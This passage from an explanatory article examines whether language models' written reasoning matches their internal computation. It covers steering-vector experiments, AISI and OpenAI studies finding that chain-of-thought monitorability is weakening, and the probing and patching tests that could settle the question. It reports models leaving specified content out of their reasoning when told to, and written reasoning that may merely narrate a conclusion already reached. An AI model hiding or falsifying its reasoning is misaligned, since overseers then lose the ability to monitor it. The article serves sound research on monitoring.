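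But Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to build each direction, because they used it to sort the vectors into successful and failed ones. Llama wrote an average of 383 tokens for ordering puzzles with seven objects. If transplanting the vector from each token had made the model pick one of the seven answers at random, about 55 vectors would have produced the right one. The average of those 55 could point towards a letter, such as "C", without containing any of the reasoning that leads to it.

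The other results fit this suspicion. Neither the average direction for a task nor the directions a program predicted from the answer-only prompt helped. On true-or-false questions, Llama wrote only three tokens. The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, because the models wrote out short calculations before answering, so the direction must have done more than supply a number. For the logic tasks, an obvious control would be to build directions for wrong answers in the same way. If those worked equally well, the method would be steering the models towards chosen answers rather than uncovering solutions.

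Even without that problem, the experiment wouldn't show that a model had solved a puzzle before writing about it. The vectors come from tokens within the reasoning, so they can contain results that the model reached by writing.

### Frontier models that write less

The most capable models can now do much more without written steps than the open models in these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before their release. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI summarises the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

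One test used maths problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

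In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's design help as well. Both trends will probably continue, because developers pursue them for other reasons. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers several times. If so, it can do more operations in sequence before each token than its number of layers suggests, as HRM does.

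The maths results don't show how large a formula GPT-6 Astra could solve without writing, because forty minutes of a student's time can't be converted into a number of search steps. The student may spend much of that time finding an idea that a model can recall at once, whereas a random SAT formula has no such idea to recall. The results do mean that a newer model may not need to write to solve a puzzle that a model from 2025 could solve only by writing, so researchers have to repeat the immediate-answer test with each new model.

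### What an internal match would require

When a network writes a DPLL run on the six-clause puzzle, the retraction is the most revealing step. Before it, the vectors should represent a, b, c and d as true. After "a is false", they should represent a as false and b, c and d as unassigned, even though "b true" and "c true" are still in the text. A probe could test this if its training examples include many retractions. Otherwise, it might learn only to output the last value written for each variable.

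Patching would then have to show that the network uses this record. Suppose the model has written "a true, b true, c true", and the experimenter changes the internal record of c to "open" without changing the text. Clause 3 should no longer force d, and clause 2 should force c again. A change that only makes the next token less predictable would not be enough. The rules of the search determine the effect each change should have, so an experimenter can predict it beforehand and compare the observed effect with that of random changes.

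When the network detects a contradiction also matters. If it is exploring "a true" as it writes, its vectors should not indicate that the branch will fail until it is close to the contradiction. Pan and colleagues' network can detect the conflict slightly before writing "backtrack", so a lead of a token or two is compatible with search. If the vectors already indicated at "Try a true" that the branch would fail, and changing that information made the model write a different verdict, the written branch would be narrating a conclusion the network had already reached. Boppana and colleagues decoded answers early in the reasoning on general-knowledge questions, which suggests that this can happen, but those questions needed no search.

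No experiment has done all of this for a general language model on a logic puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow come closest, but only for forced moves and with a network trained only on Sudoku. Sudoku is also unusually easy to probe, because "row 3 contains a 7" means the same in every puzzle and a single probe can learn it from thousands of grids. Clause 3 is different in every SAT formula, and in story puzzles even the names change, so a probe would have to detect something more abstract, such as "the clause under discussion has one literal left".

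Large models may well have such general mechanisms, since they handle clauses and names they have never seen. They may also use several methods at once, merging short implications in parallel, drafting a likely solution, and writing out only the part that is still difficult. In that case, the text could match the computation at some steps of a puzzle but not others. An experimenter would then have to test the guesses, the forced values, and the retractions separately. Companies keep the weights of the leading models private, so outside researchers can run these tests only on open models.
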